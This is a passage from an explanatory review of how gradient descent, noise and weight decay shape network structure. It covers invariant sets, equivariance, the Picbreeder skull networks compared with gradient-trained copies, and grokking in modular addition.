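An invariant set is a set of weight settings that training never leaves once it enters. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) describes two kinds that occur in most networks. In the first, two neurons in the same layer have identical incoming and outgoing weights. They respond identically to every input and receive identical gradients on any batch of examples, so every step of gradient descent or SGD changes them by the same amount. In the second, all of a neuron's weights are zero, and they stay zero if its activation function maps zero to zero. The ten-neuron counting network has 45 sets of the first kind, one for each pair of neurons, and ten of the second.

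An exact tie lasts forever, but a near tie may not. Suppose that $p$ and $q$ are unrelated, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and that two linear neurons both compute $(p+q)/2$. Each sends half its output to each answer, so the network gives $(p+q)/2$ for both. The answers are wrong, but the gradient is zero. Now shift the first neuron slightly towards $p$ and the second towards $q$, so that they compute

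$$(\tfrac12+\delta)\,p+(\tfrac12-\delta)\,q \quad\text{and}\quad (\tfrac12-\delta)\,p+(\tfrac12+\delta)\,q,$$

and shift their outgoing weights in the same way. Half the average squared error is then $\tfrac12(1-4\delta^2)^2$, and gradient flow gives

$$\frac{d\delta}{dt}=\delta-4\delta^3.$$

If $\delta$ starts at exactly zero, it stays there. But a difference of one millionth grows about 2.7-fold per unit of time and is close to $\tfrac12$ after roughly 15 units. By then, one neuron computes $p$ and the other computes $q$. Training reaches this tidy network by leaving the invariant set, which is unstable.

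Whether training stays in an invariant set therefore depends on how gradient flow changes small displacements away from it. They shrink if the loss curves upwards on either side of the set and grow if it curves downwards.

Noise can reverse this. Two identical neurons receive the same noise, so noise affects the difference between them only in proportion to how large that difference already is. Random multiplication of this kind tends to shrink a number: an increase of 50% followed by a decrease of 50% leaves only 75%. For a single sideways direction $\theta$, Chen and colleagues show that the set attracts training if

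$$L''(0)+\tfrac12 D''(0)>0,$$

where $D$ measures the strength of the noise and grows with the ratio of step size to batch size. Enough noise can hold two neurons together even when separating them would lower the loss. The proof replaces SGD with a continuous random process. For many directions at once, they give a condition that is sufficient for attraction but not necessary.

Chen and colleagues found signs of this collapse in two standard image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. After training, many layers contained large clusters of neurons with nearly identical weights. Larger steps usually left fewer independent neurons, as the theory predicts, but the effects of batch size were more complicated. Networks that trained for longer with large steps before switching to small ones had fewer independent neurons and did better on test images.

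A network with fewer independent neurons has less room for many separate rules. But the same force could merge neurons that a well-structured network would keep separate, such as those for $p$ and $q$. In a simplified linear model, Chen and colleagues show that noise stops a network from learning patterns whose signal is too weak. This helps only if the weak patterns are mostly accidents of the training data.

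### Leaving a symmetric solution

A network that recognises handwritten digits in four orientations could use one rule for all four or a separate rule for each. An equivariant network has the single rule built in because its weights are constrained so that its internal activations rotate with the image. Data augmentation instead leaves the weights unconstrained and adds rotated copies of the images to the training data. In *Optimization Dynamics of Equivariant and Augmented Neural Networks*, Nordenfors, Ohlsson and Flinth (2023) studied whether an unconstrained network that starts with equivariant weights stays equivariant during training.

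They prove that exact gradient flow preserves the symmetry, because averaging the gradient over all the rotations cancels every part that would break it. The proof requires that every rotation count equally and that the loss and activation functions respect the symmetry. The network's layers must also be compatible with the symmetry, a condition that a lopsided filter, for example, can violate. The coordinates used for the weights must not stretch some directions more than others.

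However, the symmetric set need not be stable. A solution can be a minimum among equivariant networks even though asymmetric changes to the weights would lower the loss further, in which case a small asymmetry grows during training. Building the symmetry into the architecture can therefore stabilize a solution that would be unstable with augmentation alone.

Nordenfors and colleagues trained networks with the symmetry enforced, then removed the constraint and continued with augmented data. In networks that met the theorem's conditions, the weights were about $10^{-7}$ away from the symmetric set after 50 passes through the data with full gradient descent. With SGD on batches of 25 or 100 images, the distance settled at around $10^{-3}$. With one image at a time, the networks drifted far away, probably because the asymmetries can't cancel when each update uses a single image in a single orientation.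 Networks with lopsided filters also drifted.

A penalty can draw the weights back to the symmetric set. Nordenfors and Flinth (2025), in *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance*, split the weights into a symmetric part and an asymmetric part $Y$, and add $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert Y\rVert^2$ to the loss. They prove that for any given starting distance from the symmetric set, a large enough $\gamma$ brings the network back exponentially fast. The proof assumes that the loss does not curve downwards too steeply away from the set, and that its curvature does not change too abruptly.

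They then trained networks from slightly disturbed symmetric weights. With $\gamma=1$, networks trained on augmented data stayed close to the symmetric set, while those trained without it drifted considerably. With $\gamma=0.0001$, even the networks trained on augmented data drifted.

These experiments directly test whether training stays in a well-structured set, and the result depends on batch size, architecture and the strength of the penalty. Rotational symmetry is an unusually convenient structure to test because an exact equation defines the set, so the penalty can measure how far the network is from it. We have no comparable equation for computing each reusable part once when the parts aren't known in advance.

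### Growing one unit at a time

Invariant sets can also shape how training finds a solution. A network with small random weights starts close to the point where all its weights are zero. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, argue that such a network often leaves this point along a path where it behaves as if it had only one unit. The loss falls, then levels off near a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction. The network leaves the saddle by bringing another unit into use, and the cycle repeats.

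Here, a solution is simpler if the same architecture could express it with fewer units. A unit may be a neuron, an image filter or an attention head, the component with which a language model combines information from different words. Zhang and colleagues prove that the best solution of a narrow network reappears in every wider one as a point where the gradient is zero. They also show that these points are connected by invariant sets, which are regions that gradient descent does not leave if it starts inside them.

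In some networks, the units grow one after another because a weight grows faster as it gets larger. Suppose a weight $v$ grows at the rate $v^2$, and two such weights start at 0.02 and 0.01. When the first reaches 1, the second is still below 0.02. In linear networks, the stages come from the data instead. All the neurons first learn the direction in which inputs and outputs vary together most strongly, then the weaker directions.

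If the counting network followed this pattern, it would find the single adder before the patchwork, because the adder needs one unit and the patchwork needs ten. This is a reason to doubt that patchworks are always easier to discover. But the pattern depends on two conditions. Training must start near an invariant set with too few units to solve the task, so it can't start from large random weights. The route away from each saddle must also stay near a set with only a few more units, which can fail to happen in networks with the tanh activation function. Zhang and colleagues analyse the movement mathematically only for certain two-layer networks, and rely on simulations and conjectures for deeper ones.

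Adding few units also doesn't guarantee that each represents a separate quantity. Suppose $p$ and $q$ tend to rise together, like the number of objects and their total price, and have the same variance. A linear network with small starting weights learns their sum first, since that varies most. If its two neurons represent the sum equally, the next stage separates them into one for $p$ and one for $q$. If one neuron represents the whole sum, the other learns the difference, and the neurons end up representing $(p+q)/\sqrt2$ and $(p-q)/\sqrt2$. Both networks grew one unit at a time and give the right answers, but only the first represents $p$ and $q$ in separate neurons.

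### Drift after the loss has settled

Once the loss has levelled off, noise can keep moving a network among solutions that fit equally well. Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, studied this in networks that learn to copy their input. Each of two linear layers adds its result to what it received, so the network computes

$$f(x)=(I+W_2)(I+W_1)\,x,$$

where $I$ is the operation that leaves $x$ unchanged. Setting $W_1$ and $W_2$ to zero solves the task, but so does any first layer whose effect the second layer reverses. With one-dimensional inputs, this is the $ab=1$ curve again. Training with noisy labels quickly reached the curve, then drifted along it to $(1,1)$ or $(-1,-1)$.

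To predict this drift, Arditi and colleagues used an adjusted loss that accounts for the finite size of SGD's steps:

$$F=L+\frac{\eta}{4}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla \ell_B\rVert^2.$$

The added term is the average squared size of the gradient on a random batch. Since $L$ is the same for all perfect solutions, this term alone should determine which of them SGD tends towards.

In networks with 16-dimensional inputs and equal noise on every output, the first layer ended up close to a rotation or reflection, as predicted. But the theory doesn't predict which rotation, so equal noise sets the scale of the internal signals but doesn't determine whether each neuron handles one quantity or a mixture. With unequal noise, the first layer stretched each direction in proportion to the fourth root of its noise variance. If one output had 16 times the noise variance of another, the network would stretch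 the corresponding signal twice as much, although nothing in the task is a reason to treat them differently.

Details of the network's design also changed the result. With equal noise, adding weight decay brought each layer close to copying its input, because a layer in this design does that when its weights are zero. In another test, writing each weight matrix as a product of two matrices did not change which functions the network could represent, but SGD then shrank the learned part of both layers towards zero even without weight decay.

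Arditi and colleagues do not prove that SGD converges to the predicted solutions. Their theory covers linear networks trained on fresh data at every step with a constant step size, and its predictions were less accurate for some combinations of input and label noise. They also cite a result that unequal label noise can lead to sharper solutions, so noise may not always favour flat ones.

Neuroscientists have studied a similar drift in the brain, where individual cells gradually change what they respond to even when the animal's surroundings and behaviour stay the same. In *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*, Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak trained a network to predict what an animal would see next as it moved along a track, and added noise to the weight updates. The network soon performed well, but over a much longer period fewer of its units remained active, and the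 active ones became more informative about the animal's position. Gradient descent without the added noise produced no such change. Ratzon and colleagues found the same trend in recordings of brain cells from four laboratories.

They also ran more than a thousand simulations with other tasks and learning rules. In most of them, the share of active units fell. The exceptions were runs that had not converged, runs that changed very slowly, and runs with noisy labels, where the share fell less. One reviewer pointed out that "sparseness" could mean either fewer active cells or more selective ones. A network of selective units is closer to tidy than one whose units respond to everything, but neither measure shows whether the network uses one rule for all the cases that need it. In the patchwork counting network, for example, only one neuron is active for each input, and each neuron responds only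 to its own category.

### Low-dimensional training paths

A network's predictions can change in an orderly way during training even if its internals are not orderly. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2025) discusses experiments that tracked the predictions of many different image classifiers during training. The classifiers had between 0.6 million and 50 million weights, yet 50 dimensions were enough to capture 98% of a measure of the differences between their predictions. This does not show that the classifiers all found the same simple solution, because the measure compares only their predictions.

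However, plain linear models followed similar paths, although they have no hidden neurons to organise. Mao and colleagues show mathematically that such paths arise in linear models when most of the variation in the data lies in a few directions. The length of training and the size of the starting weights relative to the target also matter. They argue that the task also explains the narrow paths of deep networks. These paths record only a network's predictions, so a one-adder network and a patchwork that gave the same predictions throughout training would follow the same path.

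## One image drawn by two differently built networks

Kumar and colleagues found a contrast between bred and trained networks that is good evidence that gradient descent can miss a well-structured solution even when one is available. The cause is less clear, because an older experiment suggests that optimizing for a fixed target may produce disorder whichever algorithm is used.

### Drawing a picture with a network

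The networks in this comparison are compositional pattern-producing networks, or CPPNs. A CPPN takes the position of one pixel and returns its colour. Its inputs are the horizontal coordinate $x$, the vertical coordinate $y$, the distance from the centre and a constant, and its outputs are hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network on every pixel draws the picture, so the picture shows the network's output for every input on the grid. Each hidden neuron also produces one number per pixel, so researchers can draw its activity as a picture too.

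CPPNs mix several activation functions. Sine waves help draw repeating patterns, and bell-shaped Gaussian curves help draw symmetric ones, because a Gaussian of $x$ has the same value at $x$ and $-x$.

For example, suppose a one-dimensional picture needs two dark spots, at $x=-0.5$ and $x=0.5$. Let $g$ be a bump that peaks at zero and vanishes half a unit away on either side. One network could draw the spots by computing

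$$g(|x|-0.5),$$

and another by computing

$$g(x-0.5)+g(x+0.5).$$

The two networks draw identical pictures, but the first has a single rule for both sides while the second has a separate rule for each. Changing 0.5 to 0.6 in the first network therefore moves both spots outwards, whereas making that change in one of the second network's two neurons moves only one spot.

### Breeding the skull, then training a copy

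Picbreeder was a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents. An algorithm called NEAT then produced the next generation by randomly changing the networks that drew the parents, such as by altering a weight or adding a neuron or a connection. The networks started tiny and gradually grew over the generations. Visitors could publish a picture for others to continue breeding, and nobody set an overall target. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 9,758 pictures that visitors published between 2008 and about 2016.

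Kumar and colleagues concentrated on one of these pictures, a skull, and repeated the analysis on a butterfly and an apple. The bred networks have irregular wiring, in which a connection may jump from an early neuron to a much later one. Gradient descent is more commonly used on dense networks, where each neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer and no others. Kumar and colleagues therefore converted each bred network into a dense one. They sorted the neurons into layers so that each neuron came after those it depended on. Where a connection skipped layers, they inserted neurons that copied the value unchanged, and they gave a weight of zero to every connection the original lacked. The converted network performs exactly the same computation, so the dense architecture contains an orderly solution.

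Kumar and colleagues then replaced the bred weights with random ones and trained the dense network to reproduce the picture at 256 by 256 pixels. They used mean squared error as the loss and trained for 100,000 steps. They call the method SGD, but every step used all 65,536 pixels, so there was no sampling noise. The settings they list don't include weight decay either, so little in this training would have moved the network from a disordered solution to a well-structured one.

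### Order in one network, disorder in the other

In the bred skull network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and continues through the later ones. Separate neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The network has only 24 distinct patterns of neuron activity, which its other neurons copy forward. In the trained network, many neurons have lopsided patterns with fine ripples that look nothing like a skull, and the two halves match only at the output. The other two pictures gave similar results. For example, the bred apple network draws the stem and the body separately before combining them, while the trained one mixes them throughout.

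Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the bred skull network, one weight changes the height of the mouth and another makes the skull wink. In the bred apple network, one weight swings the stem from side to side. Changing a weight in the trained skull network usually distorts the whole picture. Some weights in the trained apple network change the apple's size, but they change the stem as well.

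The unusual mix of activation functions might have caused the disorder, so Kumar and colleagues repeated the training with ordinary ReLU networks. Individual neurons now produced recognisable skull shapes, but with fine ripples that cancelled out at the output.

They also checked whether the trained network had order that looking at one neuron at a time would miss. First, they redrew each layer's activity along its principal components, the directions in which the activity varies most. The trained network's activity looked slightly more organised, but still far less so than the bred network's. Second, they chose a random column of a random layer's weight matrix and moved it in a random direction, which is equivalent to changing one weight after rotating the layer's activity at random. The bred network still produced symmetric variations on its picture, while the trained network still produced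 distortions.

The argument against a hidden basis is simpler for symmetry, because any mixture of symmetric patterns is symmetric. A layer that contained only symmetric patterns would therefore look symmetric in any basis. The trained network's neurons are lopsided, so they must carry information that differs between the two sides.

The checks are weaker evidence about other kinds of structure, such as representing the eyes separately from the mouth. A tidy layer might have one direction for each feature, and a random direction would almost always mix several of them. Random changes could then distort the picture even though changes along a few well-chosen directions would not.

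The bred network's success in these tests also represents fewer separate findings than the number of images suggests. Once a network has computed $|x|$ and discarded $x$, no change to its later weights can break the symmetry. Many of the symmetric variations may therefore reflect one early step that the rest of the network reuses, which is a real but single example of good structure.

### How far three pictures go

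Kumar and colleagues picked three pictures out of thousands and chose which weight changes to print. They say they tried to show both kinds of network at their best while keeping the examples representative. They have published the full set of weight changes for all three pictures, so readers can check the choice of which ones to print.

In an earlier study, *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System*, Huizinga, Stanley and Clune (2017) examined the structure of Picbreeder networks more broadly. They looked for canalization, in which some kinds of variation become easy and others become rare. For example, human leg length varies a good deal between people, but a person's two legs rarely differ much. They found that Picbreeder networks were more modular and more hierarchical than chance would predict, so the skull is not a fluke. But not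 every bred network is as orderly, since they also show a picture whose network has only a few, unhelpful ways of varying.

Kumar and colleagues judge order mostly by eye. This probably doesn't affect the basic finding, because the contrast they describe is large, but it makes it hard to tell how disordered the trained networks are or whether the ReLU networks are more ordered than the others. Symmetry, at least, would be easy to score by comparing each neuron's pattern with its mirror image.

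Two other studies found similar disorder. Sheppard and colleagues trained the butterfly network again for 50,000 steps and got irregular internals, before testing their method for encouraging order. This isn't a fully independent replication, because two of them, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, also worked on the original study. A separate group, Do and colleagues, found tangled internals in dense networks trained on these pictures.

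The training data included every pixel of the picture, leaving none for testing. This is partly a strength, because both networks had to match at every pixel, so a preference for simple functions can't explain the difference between them. But it also means the experiment can't show that the disordered network generalises worse. A CPPN can draw its picture at any resolution, so one could test it at points between the training pixels. The more serious claim is that disorder makes a network harder to adapt. The weight changes make that plausible, but Kumar and colleagues did not train either network on a new picture to see which learned faster.

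The choice of targets may also have favoured breeding. Visitors could breed networks without aiming for any particular picture, while gradient descent had to reproduce specific pictures that those networks had already drawn. A fairer comparison would give the breeding algorithm a fixed target too.

### The algorithm or the goal?

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, had already used Picbreeder's software to try to recreate six pictures that its visitors had bred. The main difference was that a computer, instead of a person, chose the parents, favouring pictures that resembled the target. The algorithm recreated the simpler pictures, but with much larger networks than the originals, and it never recreated the more complex ones.

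Since NEAT had found all six pictures before, the algorithm can't be the whole explanation. Woolley and Stanley argue that a fixed target rewards changes that immediately increase the resemblance, even if they make a poor foundation for later ones. The skull's ancestors included pictures of what looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. None resembled a skull, so a search that rewarded resemblance would probably have discarded them. Left-right symmetry appeared in this line between the 20th and 36th generations, and the skull appeared in the 74th.

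Kumar and colleagues think this order of discovery matters. A network that becomes symmetric first can add eyes to both sides with one change, whereas one that starts by matching pixels may learn the two sides separately and would then have to merge them.

Woolley and Stanley's result supports this account, but it has another possible explanation. NEAT's mutations add neurons and connections without removing them, so a longer search tends to produce a larger network whatever its objective. Size is also only a rough sign of disorder, because a large network could have many redundant parts and still be modular, like the patchwork counting network with its ten separate adders.

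Replacing the visitors with a computer removed their influence on selection as well as the open-ended path. People tend to like symmetric pictures, so visitors may have selected for symmetry directly. They may also have selected for good internal structure without ever seeing it. Huizinga and colleagues counted the published pictures that came directly from each parent, and found that better-organised networks tended to have more of them. The count is noisy, since a picture on the site's front page attracts more visitors. But the link makes sense, because a visitor is unlikely to publish anything from a parent whose variants are all ruined.

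Perhaps the most important difference between Picbreeder and ordinary training is that a bred network's success depends partly on the pictures that nearby weights would draw, because its offspring will have similar weights. In ordinary training, the loss depends only on the picture that the current weights draw. If two bred networks draw the same skull, the one that produces better variants will tend to leave more descendants. On this view, Picbreeder rewarded order indirectly, so its orderly networks aren't evidence that order appears whenever a search has no target.

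One could test this by keeping the open-ended search but having something other than people select the pictures. Earle and colleagues built a system in which AI models that can interpret images replace Picbreeder's visitors. The models' pictures were less varied and less striking than people's, and their lines of descent moved in smaller steps. One human-selected line went from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car, while a comparable AI-selected line went through a car seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament. But Earle and colleagues compared the pictures and their ancestry, not the networks' internals, so it's still unclear whether human taste was necessary for the orderly structure.

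### Keeping the wiring

Another possibility is that the bred networks are orderly because of their sparse wiring. If so, gradient descent might find an orderly solution in a network with the right connections. The evidence on this is mixed.

Kumar and colleagues took the skull's original wiring, before its conversion to a dense network, and trained it from three sets of random weights. All three runs got stuck and failed to reproduce the skull. Do and colleagues used the converted network instead. They kept its weights of exactly 0 or 1, which encode the wiring, and obtained the partly organised network mentioned earlier, in which many neurons were symmetric.

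If the zeros and ones stay fixed, missing connections stay missing and copying neurons keep copying, so training can adjust only weights that the original network also had. The different outcomes of the two experiments would then have to come from the starting weights or the training method. Do and colleagues used Adam, a version of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, and they stress that success depended on suitable settings. They don't report how many runs they tried.

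The symmetry of the neurons in Do and colleagues' network may not have come from training, either. If the wiring sends $x$ only into a neuron that computes a Gaussian of $x$, every later neuron is symmetric whatever its weights are. In that case the breeding process found the symmetry, and the researchers passed it on to the new network through the wiring.

### Pruning a trained network

Do and colleagues also tried to find good wiring without copying it from a bred network. They trained a dense network, then repeatedly removed some of its neurons and trained the rest further. To choose which neurons to remove, they paired each neuron with the one in its layer whose activity pattern was most similar, and removed one of the two at random if the similarity was above a threshold. This reduced the skull network from 5,477 weights to 343. The remaining neurons had clearer patterns, many of them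 symmetric.

They describe this as removing redundant neurons, but their similarity threshold is very low, at one divided by the number of active neurons in the layer. In a layer of 20 active neurons, two neurons count as redundant if their similarity is just over 0.05, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The method may therefore remove many neurons that have little in common with their partners. The number of weights fell to 1,404 after the first round and eventually to 343, roughly a quarter each time, as we would expect from halving every layer twice. Removing half of each layer at random and retraining would be a useful control, but Do and colleagues compared their method only with three standard pruning methods.

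The table gives the networks' scores on the test described earlier. Do and colleagues added 0.5 to each non-zero weight separately, and an AI model judged each resulting picture. The score is the fraction of weights that passed.

| Network | Skull | Butterfly | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three standard pruning methods | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Similarity-based pruning with Adam | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Similarity-based pruning with Muon | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
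| Similarity-based pruning with a more exact version of Muon | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Original bred network | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.57 |

Muon, a training method that evens out the strength of each update across directions, also reached a lower loss than Adam, so some of the disorder in these networks may come from incomplete training. Even so, the best pruned networks scored only 29% to 42% as high as the bred ones.

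These scores deserve caution for several reasons. The judge was Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, a small model that interprets images, and Do and colleagues support its verdicts only with their own visual comparisons. They also describe the test in two conflicting ways. In the main text, a weight passes if the judge answers "yes" when asked whether the picture still shows the same object. In the prompt they print, "yes" means that the picture has changed meaningfully, which could include turning into a different object. If they counted "yes" answers to that prompt as passes, a weight that ruined the picture could pass.

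The fixed size of the change is another problem, because adding 0.5 changes a weight of 5 by 10% but a weight of 0.05 by 1,000%. As with ReLU neurons, rescaling the weights into and out of a copying neuron can leave the picture unchanged but alter how much damage the test does. The scores could therefore differ between networks with the same structure.

### A narrow peak in depth

The pruning method worked only in networks of a particular depth. Do and colleagues added or removed up to three layers while keeping the other settings the same, and each picture's score peaked at one depth. The skull's peaked at 12 layers, and they report that its organised structure disappeared completely with 11 or 13.

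It's hard to see why one extra layer should matter so much, since it could copy its input. In Do and colleagues' theory, the best depth for a picture built from $P$ elementary patterns is $\lceil\log_2(P+1)\rceil$ layers. Even if all 24 distinct patterns in the bred skull network count as elementary, the formula gives five layers instead of 12. The peak might partly reflect training settings that happened to suit 12 layers, which is also the depth of the converted skull network.

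For new pictures, they suggest estimating the best depth from how well the image file compresses. Their estimates usually fall within six layers of the best depth. That narrows the search, but if being off by one layer loses the structure, someone would still have to try as many as 13 depths.

Do and colleagues also trained a single network to draw all three pictures, with an extra input to select which one, and found no organised structure after pruning. Kumar and colleagues discuss the hope that training on more examples might force a network to find what the examples have in common. A skull, a butterfly and an apple share little beyond rough symmetry, so a better test would be to train a network on a growing number of different skulls, as Kumar and colleagues propose.

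### Starting from the bred weights

None of these experiments started gradient descent from the bred weights. Kumar et al. and Sheppard et al. used random starting weights, and Do et al. either redrew the weights or pruned a network that gradient descent had already trained. The comparison therefore tests whether training enters the well-structured subset, but not whether training that starts there would stay.

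We would learn little from training the bred skull network further on its own picture, because plain gradient descent doesn't change a solution that is already perfect. A more useful experiment would be to change the target, for instance to a skull with a wider mouth. One weight in the bred network already controls the mouth, but gradient descent would adjust many weights at once, including some of the zeros that keep the network's parts separate.

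Left-right symmetry might survive this better than the separation between features. If the network and the new target were both exactly symmetric, training on every pixel at each step should preserve the symmetry, for the same reason that it preserved rotational symmetry in Nordenfors and colleagues' experiments. The skull is actually slightly lopsided, so this protection would be incomplete. No similar effect would stop the neurons for the eyes from starting to influence the mouth.

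## Experiments where the correct algorithm is known

For some small tasks, people can write down a correct algorithm, look for it inside a trained network, and set a network's weights to implement it before training begins. Networks trained on modular addition with weight decay often replace memorised answers with a general rule, so training can find a well-structured solution. Whether training keeps such a solution depends on the loss and the data. Networks that started with exactly the right weights for counting brackets kept them when trained with one loss but not with another.

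### Adding by rotation

On a twelve-hour clock, 7 + 8 is 3, because 15 is three more than 12. Mathematicians write this as 7 + 8 = 3 modulo 12. You can compute it by turning a pointer from 12. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 7 is a turn of 210 degrees and 8 is a turn of 240. Together they make 450 degrees, or one full turn plus 90, so the pointer ends at 3.

A network can do the same with sines and cosines. It represents each number $a$ as a point on a circle, $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$, where $w$ is the angle per step. It combines two numbers using formulas such as

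$$\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\,\cos wb-\sin wa\,\sin wb,$$

and gives each candidate answer $c$ the score $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is 1 when $c$ is right.

With 30-degree steps, the right answer scores 1 and the answers on either side of it score 0.87, so a small error could put one of them ahead. Adding a second pointer that moves 150 degrees per step widens the gap, because it gives those neighbours a score of −0.87. The two scores add up to 2 for the right answer and 1 for the best wrong answer. Researchers call the different step sizes frequencies.

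Rotation is a well-structured solution because the same rule covers every pair of numbers. A lookup table, the patchwork alternative, would need a separate entry for each of the 12,769 pairs in addition modulo 113.

### From memorising to a general rule

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues used strong weight decay to train a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, on 30% of those pairs. The network soon got the training pairs right but did badly on the rest. It learned to answer the rest only after thousands more passes through the data. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. They examined the network and found that it added by rotation, using five frequencies.

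They then tracked the rotation circuit through training with two measures. The restricted loss is computed from only the part of the output that comes from the five frequencies, so it shows how well the rotation rule works alone. The excluded loss is computed on the training pairs with that part removed, so it shows how much the network still relies on memorised answers.

The measures revealed three phases. The network memorised its training pairs in about the first 1,400 passes. Until about pass 9,400, the rotation circuit grew and the network came to depend on it, although performance on new pairs hardly changed. In the clean-up phase that followed, weight decay removed what was left of the memorised answers, and the network suddenly began to generalise, although the change inside it had been gradual.

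This is good evidence that training can move a network away from a patchwork solution that already fits its data. It is also consistent with the theorem that weak weight decay shrinks the weights while keeping the training loss near zero. Muşat used that idea to simulate the first layer of a network learning modular addition, holding the training loss at exactly zero. The simulated network generalised after about 1,000 steps. Its circles became equal in size and lay in perpendicular planes, so the frequencies didn't interfere with one another.

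### Why weight decay can favour the general rule

Varma, Shah and colleagues explained the switch in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023). A network can contain both a memorising circuit and a general one, and the scores they give each answer are added together. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for choosing among answers, keeps falling as the right answer's score grows, so it pushes both circuits to grow, while weight decay pushes both to shrink. The circuit that produces higher scores with the same sum of squared weights gradually replaces the other.

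Memorising requires larger weights with every additional example, while the rotation rule requires weights of about the same size regardless. Training should therefore favour the general circuit only if there are enough examples. Varma and colleagues tested this by further training networks that had already grokked, using fewer examples. Below a critical number of examples, the networks went back to memorising and lost their ability to generalise, which Varma and colleagues call "ungrokking".

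Ungrokking shows that training can move a network out of the well-structured subset. The general rule still answered every remaining example correctly, but the network lost it in further training because memorising a few answers required a smaller weight norm.

The strength of weight decay affects how long grokking takes. Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, trained transformers to add and multiply modulo 97. With a weight decay of 1.0, they generalised on addition after about 13,300 steps on average. The average rose to 28,500 steps with a weight decay of 0.3 and 98,000 with 0.1. Without weight decay, none of the networks generalised in runs of 50,000 to 250,000 steps.

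Networks can grok without weight decay. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025), Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues found that rounding errors can halt learning in networks trained without it, and that networks grokked once those errors were corrected.

### Clocks, pizzas and different seeds

Training can find at least two general rules for modular addition, which Zhong, Liu and colleagues distinguished in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). The "clock" algorithm multiplies sines and cosines as described above. The "pizza" algorithm starts by averaging the two numbers' positions on the circle.

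On a clock face, the midpoint between 7 and 8 lies in the direction of 7.5. The midpoint between 5 and 10 lies in the same direction but closer to the centre, and the midpoint between 1 and 2 is on the opposite side. All three pairs add up to 3 modulo 12, and their midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Each possible sum modulo 12 has its own line, and the lines divide the face like cuts through a pizza. The network only has to identify which line the midpoint is on, which it can do with absolute values instead of multiplication.

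The method works poorly for pairs of numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is close to the centre, where all the lines meet. The network has to rely on other frequencies for those pairs. Researchers can use this weakness to tell the two algorithms apart, since a pizza network's confidence depends on the difference between the two numbers. Zhong and colleagues found that small changes in the architecture or starting weights could determine which algorithm a network learned, and that some networks used both.

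McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one method. Their account builds on an old result about remainders. If a number from 0 to 11 leaves remainder 0 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 4, it must be 3. In the network, each frequency plays the role of a remainder by narrowing the answer down to a group of candidates, and only the right answer belongs to every group. A prime number such as 113 has no exact groups, so the network uses approximate ones. Whether clocks and pizzas count as the same solution depends on how detailed the description is, but both apply one rule to all pairs of inputs, unlike a lookup table.

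Networks that start from different random weights also differ in the frequencies they use. In *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026), three transformers trained to add modulo 53 all formed rotation circuits around the time they grokked, but they differed in which frequencies they used and how many. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026), transformers trained to add modulo 113 were using between 7 and 13 of the 56 possible frequencies when they reached 50% accuracy on unseen pairs.

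The number of frequencies can also grow after a network has grokked. In the experiments modulo 53, continued weight decay led networks to add more. Extra frequencies can reduce the total squared weight needed to beat the wrong answers by a given margin. Suppose a pointer's score grows with the cube of the size of its weights, because the network multiplies two input weights and one output weight. In the twelve-hour example, two pointers with weights of size 1 beat the best wrong answer by 1. A single pointer would need weights of size 1.95 to match that margin, and its squared weights would come to 3.8, compared with 2 for the pair.

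Theory also suggests a family of solutions rather than one. In *Why Neural Network Can Discover Symbolic Structures with Gradient-based Training*, Wang and Wang (2025) study an idealised network with infinitely many neurons. They show that exact solutions to modular addition can be assembled from simpler ones, and note that other exact solutions may exist. They also argue that training finds the assembled solutions, but this argument assumes that training treats all directions in weight space alike, a condition ordinary networks don't meet by default.

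### Several kinds of arithmetic at once

Multiplication can be turned into addition by writing numbers as powers and adding the exponents. For example, modulo 5, 3 is $2^3$ and 4 is $2^2$. The exponents add up to 5, which is equivalent to 1 because the powers of 2 repeat every four steps, so 3 × 4 = $2^1$ = 2. A well-structured network that learns both addition and multiplication could therefore use the same neurons to combine angles for both tasks, as long as it represented the inputs differently for each.

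Xu trained networks on addition and multiplication, and some also on $x^2+y^2$. Each network had a shared body and a separate output layer for each task. With weight decay, all of them eventually generalised on every task. The two-task networks usually generalised on addition and multiplication within a few hundred steps of each other. This might be because the solutions to the two tasks shared parts, but weight decay acting on the same weights could also explain the timing.

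Xu argues that the tasks are separate at the output because the weights of their output layers are almost perpendicular. This is weak evidence, because each output layer has more than 12,000 weights, and two unrelated lists of that many random numbers are almost perpendicular anyway, with a typical cosine of about 0.009. In the three-task networks, the cosines stayed between −0.010 and 0.008 throughout training, about what chance would produce.

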